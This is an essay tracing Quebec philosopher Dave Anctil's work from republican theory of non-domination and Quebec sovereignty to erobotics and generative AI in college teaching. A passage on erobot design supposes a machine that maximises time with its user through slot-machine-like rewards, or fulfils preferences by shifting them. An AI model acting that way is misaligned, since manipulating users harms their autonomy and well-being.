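# Dave Anctil: from republican political philosophy to the ethics and politics of AI in Quebec

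## Career in outline and training in political philosophy, 2002 to 2009

Dave Anctil is a Quebec philosopher who teaches at Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf in Montreal and writes on the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence (AI). He trained in political philosophy, and from 2002 to 2009 he published on political liberty, war and the claims of small nations such as Quebec. He began writing about robots and AI later.

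Most of the dates for Anctil's early career come from *Bibliographie Dave Anctil* (2022), a list of his writings compiled by the library of Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf. He wrote a master's thesis on the political theorist Hannah Arendt at the Université de Montréal in 2003. His 2008 doctoral thesis, for the same university and Paris 1 (Panthéon-Sorbonne), dealt with liberty and armies from Machiavelli to Rousseau. Before Brébeuf, he was a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer at the Université de Montréal and the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), according to the author's note in his *L'éducation supérieure à l'ère de l'IA générative* (2023). The note gives no years for those posts, but two of his articles from 2009 list UQAM as his affiliation.

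He has taught at Brébeuf since 2010, according to his profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. He also describes there his work with Simon Dubé on "erobotics", the study of erotic machines, and his affiliation with Obvia, an observatory on the social effects of AI based at Université Laval. He has kept up his older interests, and Cégep Garneau (2025) announced a lecture by him for autumn 2025 on the artifice of power from Hobbes to AI.

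A cégep is a public Quebec college that students attend between secondary school and university, to prepare either for university or for a technical occupation. Brébeuf is a private college at the same level. Anctil wrote in 2023 that all his college teaching had been in pre-university programmes and that he had also done some university teaching.

### From Arendt to the citizen army

Anctil's master's thesis is titled "Hannah Arendt: liberté politique et critique de la modernité" (political liberty and the critique of modernity). He continued to draw on her work for several years, publishing an essay in 2006 on her place among republican thinkers and a chapter in 2007 on her "Machiavellian" thinking about liberty. His 2003 essay ends with an idea he took from her, that people create power by acting together and that a political community is worth having because it lets them do so.

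Anctil's doctoral thesis is titled "La république à l'épreuve de l'empire : liberté politique et démocratisation de la Res Militaris ...". *Res militaris* is Latin for military affairs. The title refers to an old problem. A free people needs an army to stay free, but that army can also overthrow them or lead them into conquest. Republican writers therefore asked who should serve in the army and who should control it. Machiavelli wanted Florence to replace its hired soldiers with its own citizens. Rousseau told the Poles that every citizen should serve as a soldier out of duty, and that no one should do so as a profession.

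The year after his thesis, Anctil returned to Rousseau's view of war in *La liberté républicaine et la démocratisation du régime international* (Anctil, 2009). He defended Rousseau against the charge that his sovereign people is a crowd with unlimited power. In Rousseau's republic, the people is master of the state but also subject to its laws, so its power comes with discipline. Anctil reads Rousseau as opposing militarism and holding that a regime's peacefulness depends on its citizens' liberty. He admits in a note that Rousseau sometimes recommended isolation, particularly for Corsica and Poland, and despaired of seeing republics flourish among ambitious monarchies.

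### Freedom as non-domination

Most of Anctil's arguments in these years use an idea from neo-republicanism, a revival of the republican view of liberty led by the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner. In summer 2009 Anctil and Alice Le Goff, of the Université de Versailles-Saint-Quentin, edited a group of articles on this idea for *Les ateliers de l'éthique*, the journal of the Université de Montréal's ethics research centre. The contributors applied it to the ethics of care, multiculturalism, social esteem and the economist Amartya Sen's work on capabilities. The group ends with Le Goff and Anctil's *Entretien avec Cécile Laborde* (2009), an interview with a political theorist who wanted to combine republican theory with critical social theory.

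*Le néo-républicanisme* (Le Goff and Anctil, 2009) starts from the distinction Isaiah Berlin made famous between negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, and positive liberty, mastery of oneself. For Pettit, liberty is the absence of mastery by someone else.

The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The master could still step in at any time, for any reason or for none, so the slave does as he likes only by luck and only while he keeps the master's good will. Pettit concludes that the slave is dominated, and so unfree, although nobody interferes with him. If liberty were only the absence of interference, it would be hard to say what this slave lacks.

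Interference without domination is possible too. Pettit counts interference as arbitrary when it does not fit the interests of the person affected, as that person understands them. Interference that serves a common interest is not arbitrary. A speed limit that drivers can contest through their representatives restricts all of them but does not dominate them. Liberals who see every law as a loss of liberty would count the speed limit as a loss too, though perhaps a justified one.

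Non-domination means that nobody is able to interfere arbitrarily in a person's choices. Le Goff and Anctil compare it to immunity, which protects a person whether or not they are exposed to a disease, while someone who is merely healthy may have no protection. They add that domination is common knowledge between the parties. Master and slave both know that the master has power over the slave, and each knows that the other knows it.

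Republicans call private domination, such as that by a master, an employer or a husband, *dominium*, and domination by the state *imperium*. A state strong enough to protect people from each other can dominate them itself, so citizens need ways of watching it. Pettit does not think that consent is enough. Explicit consent from every individual is unattainable, and if tacit consent is enough, any decision that does not drive people to revolt passes the test. A majority's consent can permit arbitrary treatment of a minority. He relies instead on citizens' standing power to contest what the government does and on the constitutional dispersal of powers.

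Two defenders of negative liberty, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, deny that the slave's case calls for a new concept. Carter measures a person's freedom by the sets of actions the person could perform together, weighted by the probability that each set will be available, so the slave's insecurity already lowers his measured freedom. If there is one chance in a hundred that the master turns harsh this year and forbids everything, the slave loses about a hundredth of his freedom on Carter's measure, and less if the master is more dependable. Kramer also works with probabilities, and ties unfreedom to plausible threats of interference. If they are right, republicans and liberals agree about what liberty is, and republicans just value security and predictability more.

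Pettit had said that arbitrary interference must be impossible, and that a probability close to zero is not enough. Carter thought that Pettit's claims about law and liberty were rhetoric. He argued that law can be more than a means to liberty only for someone who treats obedience to law as part of being free, and neither Pettit nor Skinner wants to accept that view.

In the fuller reply that Le Goff and Anctil report, Pettit requires non-interference to be highly probable given what everyone now wants. It must also remain probable if the person came to want something else, or if other people came to feel differently about what that person does. The second requirement holds however unlikely those changes are, so the figure of one in a hundred in the example doesn't matter. If the master does turn harsh, the slave has no protection, whereas the law still protects a free citizen whose neighbour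 turns hostile.

This seems to be a good answer, but it does not refute Carter. It replaces strict impossibility with a probability that survives changes of mind, and Le Goff and Anctil themselves say that Pettit is now talking about something different. He means freedom as a social status, while Carter and Kramer mean freedom in a more general and formal sense, so Carter can accept the distinction and keep his measure. Le Goff and Anctil then ask whether liberals, if they can accept an ideal of non-domination after all, will also accept the radical public policies that Pettit derives from it. They leave the question open, though they go on to describe neo-republicanism as "post-liberal".

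### Small nations and Quebec

Anctil had already applied the example of the kindly master to whole peoples. *Petites nations et républicanisme* (Anctil, 2003) considers small nations inside larger states, such as Quebec, Catalonia and Scotland. Even if the central government treats such a nation with respect and the nation is well off, it is not free in the republican sense, because its good fortune depends on an outside power's good will, which a change of government could alter. Anctil writes that the central government must be unable to interfere arbitrarily, not just unlikely to. This applies to a group the point that Carter and Kramer dispute.

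Using language rights as his example, he argues that a liberal theory is compatible with the Canadian federal state recognising or tolerating such rights for Quebec while keeping the power to suspend or strike them down, in a crisis or when it judges that they conflict with individual rights. Republicans must object to this arrangement, because whoever can withdraw a right has power over the people who enjoy it. He concludes that rights need the backing of political powers, which for a nation means self-government.

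Anctil builds on the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, who had defended group rights within liberalism. Kymlicka distinguishes national minorities, which have their own institutions and usually their own territory, from immigrant groups and social movements. Anctil wants more than Kymlicka's protections, but he holds that a collective right must make a difference to the individuals in the group, which is not an end in itself. He also adopts the political scientist Stéphane Paquin's practical argument that open world markets have reduced the advantages of belonging to a large state, so a national minority loses less by leaving one.

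Anctil goes further than Pettit, who says little about nations and would accept either independence or sufficient autonomy. He grants that accommodation is usually prudent, to avoid conflict or economic instability. But he prefers full sovereignty where it is possible, because states are the only territorial authorities that the international system fully recognises.

The argument shows more clearly that a revocable right is weak than that a nation needs its own state. A federal constitution that the central government cannot change alone would also prevent much interference, but Anctil gives that possibility little attention. Independence would create new minorities, whose position in the new state would be like Quebec's in Canada now. His general remedies, equal civic powers and constitutional limits, would have to work for them too. He also sets Indigenous nations aside in a note for lack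 of space, which is a large omission in the case of Quebec, though he says that most of the argument should apply to them and that they usually do not want an independent state.

Anctil also wrote on these subjects for a wider public in *L'Action nationale*, a pro-independence Quebec review. Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf lists fifteen essays he published there between 2003 and 2009, as well as ten book reviews. Quebec is the most frequent subject, as in "Un grand destin pour une petite république" (a great destiny for a small republic, 2005) and a 2008 essay on Quebec's future and the Canadian "petro-oligarchy". Two other essays from 2008 discussed Kosovo and Flemish Belgium. Anctil also wrote about war, in "La guerre d'Afghanistan et le libéralisme offensif" (2008) and "Les raisons de la guerre" (2009), and about politicians of the time, including Michael Ignatieff, Barack Obama and Nicolas Sarkozy.

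### Security and liberty between states

War between free peoples poses a problem that a master's power over a slave does not. Citizens can escape each other's arbitrary power by living under a common law, but states have no common government. Anctil (2008), in his review *De l'insécurité globale à la liberté pour tous*, found a republican answer in *Bounding Power* by Daniel Deudney, an international relations theorist at Johns Hopkins University. The review appeared in an issue of the cultural magazine *Spirale* on just and unjust wars.

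Deudney argues that the two main schools of international relations, realism and liberalism, both descend from an older republican tradition and have each kept only part of it. Realists since Hobbes end the anarchy among individuals by placing them under a sovereign state, but this creates a second anarchy among the states. Liberals since Kant hope to contain that second anarchy under a higher law of human rights. Both schools use a hierarchy to control disorder. Republicans looked for an arrangement in which the parties keep order by restraining one another, without a hierarchy. Deudney coins the word "negarchy" for this arrangement.

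On this view, protection from violence is the first liberty, so security and liberty are not simply rivals. Republicanism was a practice of collective defence before it was a doctrine about constitutions. Free peoples are all exposed to outside violence, and as weapons and contacts bring them within each other's reach, the liberty of each depends more on what the others do. This shared danger gives them a reason to bind themselves together. Deudney's cases include the American states after they broke with Britain, the Dutch provinces after they broke with Spain, and European integration after the wars between the continental powers. In his account, common law follows from such interests and could not have come before them. He ends by giving priority to controlling nuclear arsenals and cross-border terrorism.

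Anctil called Deudney's book one of the most important theoretical contributions to its field in recent years. He also thought its range, from ancient Greece to the present, was unrealistic, and said that Deudney sometimes uses rich and complex thinkers merely to support his own argument. The examples raise a further doubt because they are all cases in which danger did bring peoples together, and Anctil himself notes that insecurity is necessary but not sufficient for an international society.

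In his 2009 article, Anctil asked how a republic committed to non-domination should treat others. He argued that it cannot promote this ideal at home while behaving arbitrarily abroad. It should also assume that any intervention may count as arbitrary interference to the people subjected to it, and distrust its own citizens' wish to spread liberty by force. Anctil made an exception for protecting civilians from massacre. He held that a republic has a duty to take part if the foreseeable results are very good and the action can be authorised by reliable, recognised institutions.

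James Bohman, an American philosopher, had drawn a bolder conclusion from the same ideal. International authority is scattered among states, the United Nations and other bodies, with no government above them. Bohman thought this left the strongest states too free from interference and everyone else exposed to them. He wanted supranational institutions to interfere more. Humanity would form a single political community, and free deliberation across borders would give these institutions their legitimacy.

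Anctil agrees that democracy is the right instrument, but thinks that Bohman expects too much of it. Drawing on the social theorist Jon Elster, he argues that fully impartial deliberation almost never occurs, and that shared cultural biases even help people understand each other and coordinate. Established democracies do not treat deliberation as their supreme rule. They also value majority decision, the protection of minorities and constitutional limits, and they leave some technical questions to experts or unelected bodies. Anctil therefore thinks it unreasonable to hold international institutions, which are still being built, to a stricter standard. He also considers humanity as a political community to be a moral fiction, which makes it hard to build an institution on it.

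He proposes a more modest impartiality, which he calls non-indifference to the interests of others. Following Pettit, he separates what people must honour from what they should promote. They must honour basic rights and the laws of a republic, and they should promote many other goods, including public deliberation.

The state remains central for Anctil. Only states can sign treaties and take part in United Nations decisions, and a people without one may face forced assimilation or repression with few means of defence. He cites the geographer Michel Foucher's count of nearly 26,000 kilometres of new political borders since 1991 as evidence against the view that the nation-state is fading. He thus returns to the 2003 argument for sovereignty, now as part of a general account of international order.

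The positive proposal rests on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who calls a regime democratic to the degree that consultation between the state and its citizens is broad, equal, protected and mutually binding. A country can become more or less democratic in this sense, and what it needs depends on its history. Russia, China and the former Yugoslavia inherited strong states, so democratising them requires monitoring public power more closely and dispersing it. Haiti and Jamaica have weak states, and people there need a stronger one to protect them from violent and criminal elites. The ideal of non-domination therefore supports opposite policies, which curb domination by the state (*imperium*) in the first group and domination by private individuals and groups (*dominium*) in the second.

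Under this plan, international institutions help societies to democratise and correct those that slip back. The proposal is more usable than Bohman's, but it deals less with his original complaint. A democratic state can still dominate a weaker one, and Anctil's remedies are those a sovereign state can obtain for itself. Allies, treaty guarantees, and diplomatic and military resources are what small countries have least of. He also does not expect democratisation to happen by itself. The main obstacles he names are privatisation and secrecy, including inside the supranational bodies that regulate the world economy. Older republicans called such tendencies corruption, and Anctil makes resisting it the first aim of a freer world.

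## Teaching at Brébeuf and the turn to AI and robots, 2010 to 2022

Anctil began writing for college students before he joined Brébeuf in 2010. In 2008 he published an introduction to political science with J. Paquin and Benoît Dubreuil, a philosopher and political scientist. A school edition of Hobbes's *Leviathan* came out in 2009, followed by editions of Rousseau's *Social Contract* in 2012 and Mill's *On Liberty* in 2013, according to Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf's bibliography.

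In 2013 Anctil and Dubreuil published two textbooks, one on political ideologies and one on political regimes. Anctil is the only named author of the 2019 edition of the first, which the publisher CEC sells to colleges in a set called *Science politique en fascicules* (political science in booklets). He published a new edition of the second with B. Giguère-de Carufel in 2021. CEC published all these books. Anctil also published *Penser les institutions* (thinking about institutions, 2012) with the philosophers David Robichaud and Patrick Turmel, through a university press. According to its subtitle, it is an introduction to the challenges facing political philosophy today.

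The bibliography lists no journal articles by Anctil between 2013 and 2019. Besides the textbooks, it has only a 2017 dictionary entry on the philosopher Michel Seymour. There is therefore little public record of the years when his interests moved towards AI, and the best early sign of the change is a debate from 2012.

### The origins of hierarchy

That spring the journal *Philosophiques* published a discussion of Dubreuil's book *Human Evolution and the Origins of Hierarchies*. Dubreuil (2010) asked why the dominance hierarchies typical of primates disappeared in the human lineage, and why hierarchy returned with the large societies of the Neolithic. He explains both changes through punishment. People enforce shared norms by punishing those who break them, and emotions such as anger and shame make this work. A band of thirty can shame a thief, but in a city of thirty thousand social ties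 are weaker and punishment is harder to organise, so people hand it over to third parties and eventually to a state.

Anctil (2012), in *L'anthropologie politique et le matérialisme décomplexé*, welcomed the approach and argued that the human sciences could no longer dismiss naturalism, which uses biology and the study of the mind to help explain culture and institutions. Human brains produce and interpret all cultural information, so inherited mental capacities limit what a culture can pass on. But he declined to judge the zoology and neuropsychology in the book's first three chapters, which he said were well beyond his competence.

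His main criticism was that Dubreuil gave too much weight to cognition and too little to conflict. Most institutional changes known to historians came with struggles over authority or under an outside threat, and Anctil thought that rivalry over material resources explained more of them than the cost of punishment did. His example was Eurasia, where the many plants and animals that could be domesticated made farming more productive and helped create hierarchical, conquering societies and some of the first states. He wanted political anthropology to become "biohistorical", studying how climate, geography and microbes have affected societies and how societies have affected nature.

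In *Réponse à mes critiques*, Dubreuil (2012) accepted that a satisfactory account would need to cover conflict and material factors more fully, and added that the role of technology, including weapons, farming methods and means of communication, could fill a book of its own. His reply to another critic, Luc Faucher, also answers part of Anctil's objection. He explained there that hierarchies appear because they let larger groups hold together where competition with other groups would otherwise eliminate them, so his theory already includes conflict between groups. Anctil's objection is stronger for struggles within a group over land or surplus, although Dubreuil had also discussed how rulers escape control and exploit the people who depend on them.

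In the exchange, Anctil showed an interest in the cognitive and evolutionary sciences, though he read them as an outsider and ranked ecology above psychology. He also suspected that the human sciences, by giving so much weight to language and ideas, encourage societies to overestimate their ability to adapt to climate change through culture and technology.

### From armies to intelligent machines

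In March 2019, Anctil had just started teaching a course called "Penser l'intelligence artificielle" (thinking about artificial intelligence). In *Let's Talk About Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Marc-André Otis (2019), a social sciences student at Brébeuf, asked him about his qualifications. Anctil answered that as an ethicist and political scientist he had closely studied military intelligent systems for about 15 years, and that more recently he had worked as a cognitive scientist on AI and social robotics (robots that interact with people). He said he was not a computer scientist but understood the technology well enough and had a few programming projects of his own.

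Fifteen years before the interview, Anctil was between his master's thesis and his doctoral thesis on liberty and armies. The college's bibliography, which runs to March 2022, lists that thesis and several writings on war, but no title on military AI, drones or autonomous weapons. He may have read about the subject or taught it without publishing on it. Asking who controls an armed robot follows naturally from asking who controls an army, but the listed titles don't show when he took that step.

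His profile on The Conversation describes a wider aim, the "democratization" of AI and robotics and their integration into the social sciences and humanities. It also mentions a project with the media school at UQAM on the epistemology of intelligent objects, or the questions about knowledge that they raise. In the interview, he said that students who dislike coding or advanced mathematics should not become computer scientists, but that everyone would soon be working with intelligent systems and should learn the basic concepts.

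When Otis asked whether AI would take people's jobs, Anctil said people should fear climate change and the concentration of wealth rather than computers and robots taking over. He argued that the world was close to ecological collapse and that most of its wealth went to the richest one per cent. He would have been very concerned about AI in a fair and just world, but he thought the actual world had more urgent problems.

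These dangers are harder to separate than his answer implies. If a few owners receive most of the gains from new technology, as he believed, then AI that replaces paid work is likely to concentrate wealth further, and anyone who fears that concentration has reason to fear AI even if people keep control of it.

Anctil took military uses of AI very seriously. He told Otis that an AI arms race with China was "a reality" and involved more than drones and killer robots, since AI could also be used to manipulate people through social media or bring down a country's infrastructure. He considered China especially dangerous because its government faced no democratic or judicial oversight. As evidence of the race, he mentioned the worries of leading AI researchers and China's supercomputers. He inferred that many military projects were under way but named none. A short student interview left little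 room for detail, but what he offered is better evidence of China's capacity to compete than of a race between particular programmes.

Anctil also had an ambitious hope for AI. After many years of studying war, domination and genocide, he said, he wanted to know whether people could create better versions of themselves to protect humanity from itself. Intelligent systems already helped with decisions in finance, science and medicine, and he thought they might also help protect the environment and improve democratic and judicial institutions. He did not know whether this would work but believed people had to try.

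In the same interview he said that controlling new technology was a matter for democratic decision, and that this required wise leaders and informed citizens. But if people now decide so badly that they need AI's help, it is not obvious that they will control AI well. A system that improves public judgement could also be used by others for the mass manipulation he warned about.

The ideas can still fit together if the help is limited and open to checking. Suppose a parliament uses an AI system to forecast flood damage under several building plans. Members can compare earlier forecasts with what happened, ask for a second model and reject the advice. If the system also ranks the plans, the ranking depends on how much a flooded farm counts against a flooded suburb, which is a political choice. Finance and medicine are easier cases because the people involved more often agree on what a good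 result is. Anctil did not distinguish forecasting from ranking in the interview, but his hope depends on a distinction like this. If citizens had to accept advice they could not contest, they would be relying on the good will of whoever built the system, a position he called unfree in his earlier work on non-domination.

### Erobotics

Anctil did his main published research on machines in these years with Simon Dubé, then a doctoral student in psychology at Concordia University in Montreal. They introduced the idea of "erobotics" in 2019 at a symposium of Acfas, a French-language learned society, and set out the field in a long article the next year. According to the article, both contributed equally to its ideas, and Dubé led the writing and editing.

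In *Foundations of Erobotics*, Dubé and Anctil (2020) define erobots as artificial erotic agents and the technologies behind them. The word combines the Greek *erôs* with "bot". Sex robots are the best-known kind, but the term also covers erotic chatbots, virtual partners and characters projected into a room through special glasses. Erobotics studies how people and these machines interact and change each other, and it aims to guide the design of machines that benefit people.

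Dubé and Anctil grade erotic technology by its agency, on a scale from 0 to 5 modelled on the one for self-driving cars. Agency here means the ability to act in the world to achieve goals, which does not require consciousness. A doll is at level 0. A sex toy that adjusts to its user's pressure is at level 1, and an erotic video game with many programmed responses is at level 2. Level 3 machines, such as the artificial companion Harmony, learn from their users, so even their designers cannot fully predict them. A level 4 machine would form models of itself and its surroundings and adapt the way it learns. Level 5 would require general intelligence. In 2020, they knew of no level 4 erobot and reported that most leading researchers thought general intelligence was decades away, a view that predates today's large language models. They did not think erobotics needed general intelligence, since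 people already fall in love with dolls.

The article's central model is a loop. People learn what attracts them partly by linking pleasure to the features that came with it, so someone whose first rewarding intimate experiences are with a machine may come to prefer features that only machines have. Companies then make more of what users choose, and the new machines shape the next users' experiences. Laws, schools, the media and social norms also adjust, and in turn influence what people want and what companies build. Dubé and Anctil suggest that a process like natural and sexual selection drives the loop, with users' choices determining which traits survive from one generation of machines to the next.

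They illustrate the main danger with a hypothetical company that offers 150 traits, divided equally between bodies, personalities and behaviours. After a year, it finds that 90 per cent of its users have chosen from only 90 of the 150 traits. An automated recommender system, like those used for films or music, then cuts back the other 60. Much of human sexual diversity lies in minority preferences, so this narrows the range on offer and may also narrow people's desires.

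This is a hypothesis, and the article presents no original data to test it. The authors acknowledge that most of the model's details are unknown. They also say that people grow bored with repetition and look for novelty, which would give companies a reason to keep unusual traits. A virtual trait also costs little to keep in a catalogue. The authors identify ways in which machines could change desire but do not say how strong each one is, so it is hard to tell what result would count against the model.

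Dubé and Anctil draw their design guidelines from the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed goal. An erobot told to satisfy its user might try to maximise the time they spend together. It could vary its rewards as a slot machine does, encouraging compulsive use and leaving the user more isolated. Russell proposes instead that a machine should aim only to fulfil human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

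A machine has a reason to ask what its user wants only if it is uncertain, because it can then learn from a question or a refusal. Dubé and Anctil therefore expect an erobot designed to be uncertain to seek consent before, during and after an encounter. They repeat Russell's advice to limit how certain a machine may become and to add safeguards against users who want to harm others.

The guidelines don't fit the model well. If machines change what people want, an erobot could fulfil its user's preferences by shifting them towards ones that are easier to fulfil. Dubé and Anctil recognise that contact with erobots changes preferences, and answer that a good machine would adapt and might nudge people towards their higher goals, such as well-being, but they leave open who decides which goals are higher. They also concede that some companies may find compulsive use profitable, and reply that well-designed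 machines could arguably make more money. If that guess about the market is wrong, the guidelines give companies no reason to follow them.

### Consent and the case against sex robots

Critics of sex robots fear that the robots will make it normal to treat women as objects. A robot built to look like a woman is always available and has no wishes that its owner must respect. These critics think its users come to believe that men are owed sex, and treat real women accordingly.

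Dubé and Anctil accept that erobots could reinforce such attitudes, particularly if companies design them only for profit or for what most users choose. They propose that developers offer a wide range of bodies and personalities, since erobots can take any form, and involve people with different lives and preferences in the design. Erobots could also teach users about consent and respect, and let them practise communication and compromise before they have a human partner.

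This answers the complaint about stereotypes better than the complaint about consent. Under Russell's first principle, the machine has no interests of its own. It can ask whether the user agrees, but it cannot refuse for its own sake, and the critics think users will unlearn how to respect another person's refusal. A machine could simulate a refusal for practice, but the user would know that the refusal reflected nobody's wishes. Whether such practice improves or worsens behaviour towards people is an empirical question, and Dubé and Anctil themselves called the evidence scarce in 2020.

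Among the benefits they hoped for, ISPR's *Beyond sex robots* (2019), a popular account of the field, mentioned helping people who have trouble finding partners, treating fear of intimacy, and helping trauma victims get reacquainted with their bodies. Free Malaysia Today's *Erobotics* (2020) reported a more unusual proposal, to provide erobots for astronauts. Dubé and Anctil argued that abstinence may not suit everyone on a mission, and that ignoring emotional and sexual needs could put the mission at risk.

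### Erobots in the laboratory

Another possible use was research on sex itself. In the 1960s William Masters and Virginia Johnson observed people having sex while instruments recorded their responses. Dubé, Santaguida and Anctil (2022) point out in *Erobots as research tools* that few ethics boards would now allow this. Researchers today more often show volunteers a video in a laboratory, which is far from ordinary sex, or ask them to keep a diary at home, where the researchers control very little. One study cited in the paper found stronger genital arousal in healthy women at home than in the laboratory.

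An erobot could give every participant the same stimulation while recording the response. Participants could stop it immediately, and nobody would risk pregnancy or feel pressure from a human partner. Robots can touch and be touched, but dolls with robotic heads cost between 6,000 and 15,000 US dollars. Virtual reality headsets cost a few hundred, and researchers can use them to change the partner, the setting and the participant's appearance. The three authors expected virtual reality to remain the leading tool for some years. It also had the best supporting evidence, including a study in which women reported more arousal from three-dimensional erotica than from ordinary video.

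The authors also suggest that erobots could be used to research subjects too dangerous to study between people, since a machine cannot be hurt. But participants know this too, and it may change how they behave. Someone may be rough with a robot in a way they would never be with a person. Realistic androids may reduce the problem for some responses. The authors cite evidence that the brain reacts to them much as it does to humans, but this falls well short of showing that people treat the two alike.

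Privacy is a second difficulty. In 2020 Dubé and Anctil warned that companies could sell intimate data from erobots and that others could use it to coerce people. The 2022 article mostly treats the ability to record almost everything a participant does as an advantage, and does not discuss how researchers should protect the recordings.

Anctil also worked with Dubé, Santaguida and six other colleagues on an online survey of 365 adults about the stigma of using sex toys, erotic chatbots, virtual partners and sex robots. Participants perceived more stigma the more humanlike the product was, and women and men perceived the same amount. The survey used a convenience sample, so the figures may not hold for the general public. The result still poses a problem for the laboratory proposal, because the most realistic machines, which would make the best substitutes for human partners, may also be the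 ones that volunteers are most embarrassed to use.

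## The 2023 argument about generative AI in higher education

OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge on 30 November 2022, and it soon reached Anctil's students. He responded in spring 2023 with "L'éducation supérieure à l'ère de l'IA générative" (higher education in the age of generative AI), published in *Pédagogie collégiale*, a journal for Quebec college teachers. Anctil thought generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, could now do most of the cognitive tasks that colleges teach and assess. He thought colleges should change their assessments immediately.

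Anctil starts his argument by describing a large language model as a network of billions of artificial neurons. During training, the network turns enormous amounts of text into statistical relations among billions of items, which it represents as vectors (lists of numbers). Developers then correct it using people's feedback on its answers. When a user types a request, the model uses these relations to predict a good response, whereas a search engine looks for existing documents.

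Anctil concludes that models organise knowledge rather than store copies. A model asked for a picture in the style of Picasso uses patterns it learned from his paintings and from texts about them, not a database of the paintings. It produces something new, much as a painter who had studied Picasso would. Experts get better results than novices because they can describe what they want in more detail.

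To show what models could do, Anctil cites a Microsoft Research report on an early version of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. He reads it as showing performance near or above human level on every task measured. But he adds that such tests measure performance, not the process behind it. Some animals with very different kinds of intelligence match or beat humans at particular tasks, and researchers had barely begun to study how large models work.

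That caution also applies to his own claims that models understand the works they imitate and have cognitive processes of their own, since test scores cannot establish either. His argument about teaching does not depend on these claims. If a program can write a passing essay, an essay written at home no longer shows what the student can do.

As of late 2026, AI systems far outperform GPT-4, so Anctil's claim about performance now looks cautious. His contrast between organising knowledge and storing copies looks too sharp, because models can also reproduce some passages of their training text almost word for word.

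### Integrity rules and detectors

College and university integrity rules assume that students do all the intellectual work in what they hand in. Anctil argues that this assumption was out of date well before ChatGPT. Programs such as Rephraser had been rewording copied passages for at least five years. A student could translate an English source into French with Google Translate or DeepL, make a few changes, and check whether the plagiarism detector Turnitin would catch it before handing it in. Grammarly helped mediocre writers produce good work without copying anyone.

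Academic rules did not clearly forbid all student uses of generative AI. Generated text that copies no source is not plagiarism in the usual sense, and lists of banned practices rarely mentioned chatbots. Anctil did not think adding them to those lists would be enough.

He also expected technical solutions to fail. He called it practically impossible to detect fraudulent use of the new applications, because their output is original and resembles the work of an expert writer drawing on sources. Detectors rely on statistics, so he thought their results would always be open to challenge, and that students could get around them with simple instructions found online. For the same reason, he dismissed digital watermarks, which are hidden patterns that developers can build into a model's output.

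The claim that detectors cannot prove cheating is better supported than the claim that they cannot detect it. Commercial detectors have improved since 2023, and calling detection "practically impossible" is probably too strong now for text that a student pastes in unchanged. But a detector's flag still doesn't prove that a student cheated. Suppose a teacher receives 600 essays, 100 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest essays will flag 95 essays, five of them by honest students. The teacher has good reason to look more closely at all 95, but cannot tell from the score alone which five students are innocent.

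Researchers who need to know what students can do without AI still rely on supervision. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) accepted only exams that students sat in person under supervision, mostly on paper. An honour code or written ban was not enough. They excluded ten sets of class results from their analysis of learning because the assessments did not meet this standard. They did not test detectors, but their use of supervised exams matches what Anctil recommended to colleges.

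### Two approaches

Anctil's first approach, which he calls *contournement* (going around the problem), is for colleges to bring their most important assessments back into the classroom, where teachers can control the conditions. This protects fairness as well as integrity, since students who write without a chatbot no longer compete with those who use one.

Anctil admits that if colleges return to exams, students may lose some variety in their work. Quebec students of that generation had grown up with project-based teaching, and projects can be more creative and complex than exams. He suggests group work and laboratory sessions that don't need computers, which would preserve some of that variety. Long research essays are harder to keep, because students cannot do weeks of reading and rewriting under a teacher's supervision.

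The second approach, integration, is meant to make up for this loss. Colleges would train teachers to identify tools that are safe, ethical and suited to their subjects, and then to work out how to use them in teaching and assessment. Students would learn to use AI honestly and critically. Anctil rightly treats the two approaches as complementary, since a teacher can let students practise with AI more freely if a supervised exam will later test what they have learned.

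His main example of integration is an exercise in writing arguments. This skill takes a lot of practice, and no teacher has time to go through every student's sentences and paragraphs. In the exercise, the student first writes a paragraph of explanation or argument based on the course. The student then pastes it into a chatbot with the teacher's prewritten request for the paragraph's strengths and weaknesses under stated criteria, a detailed explanation of any errors, and suggestions for improvement. The student revises and can repeat the process. The teacher may then ask the student for a written progress report and use it to assess effort and improvement before exams taken without help.

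A student might argue, for instance, that Hobbes's subjects may never resist their sovereign because they have authorised everything he does. A useful reply from the chatbot would include the counterexample that Hobbes lets a subject resist someone who comes to kill him, and leave the student to work out how the argument could allow for that. The exercise fails if the chatbot supplies a corrected paragraph, which it could do if the student asks for "suggestions".

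Anctil expects students to discover their weaknesses quickly this way, without fear of being judged or of bothering anyone. The teacher's prepared request also helps with a problem Anctil noted earlier, that novices get worse results than experts because they don't know what to ask for. The progress report is the weak point, because a student could have the chatbot write it too and, by Anctil's own account of detection, the teacher could not prove it. The unassisted exam is therefore the only reliable way to check whether the student has learned anything.

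### What trials of AI tutors found

Anctil wrote that research on good uses of generative AI in teaching was in its infancy and that scientific studies would be needed. Large trials have since produced conflicting results. None tests his exercise, but they are relevant to its assumptions.

The clearest gain came from an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, which Google DeepMind and its partners ran with 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reported that students whose teachers used Google's Gemini in mathematics lessons scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2 per cent. Students already stronger in mathematics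 gained most.

Google was testing its own product, although it registered the trial in advance. Teachers designed the lessons, led class discussion and moved around the room helping pairs of students, so the lessons may have contributed as much to the gain as the chatbot did. Anctil, by contrast, wanted college students to practise writing on their own from a prepared request. Stronger students also gained more, which is a concern for his plan because he hoped to help students whose difficulties teachers have no time to address.

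Most students in a Tennessee study made little use of their AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Some grades used the online practice platform Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Scores in those grades rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the platform achieves without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

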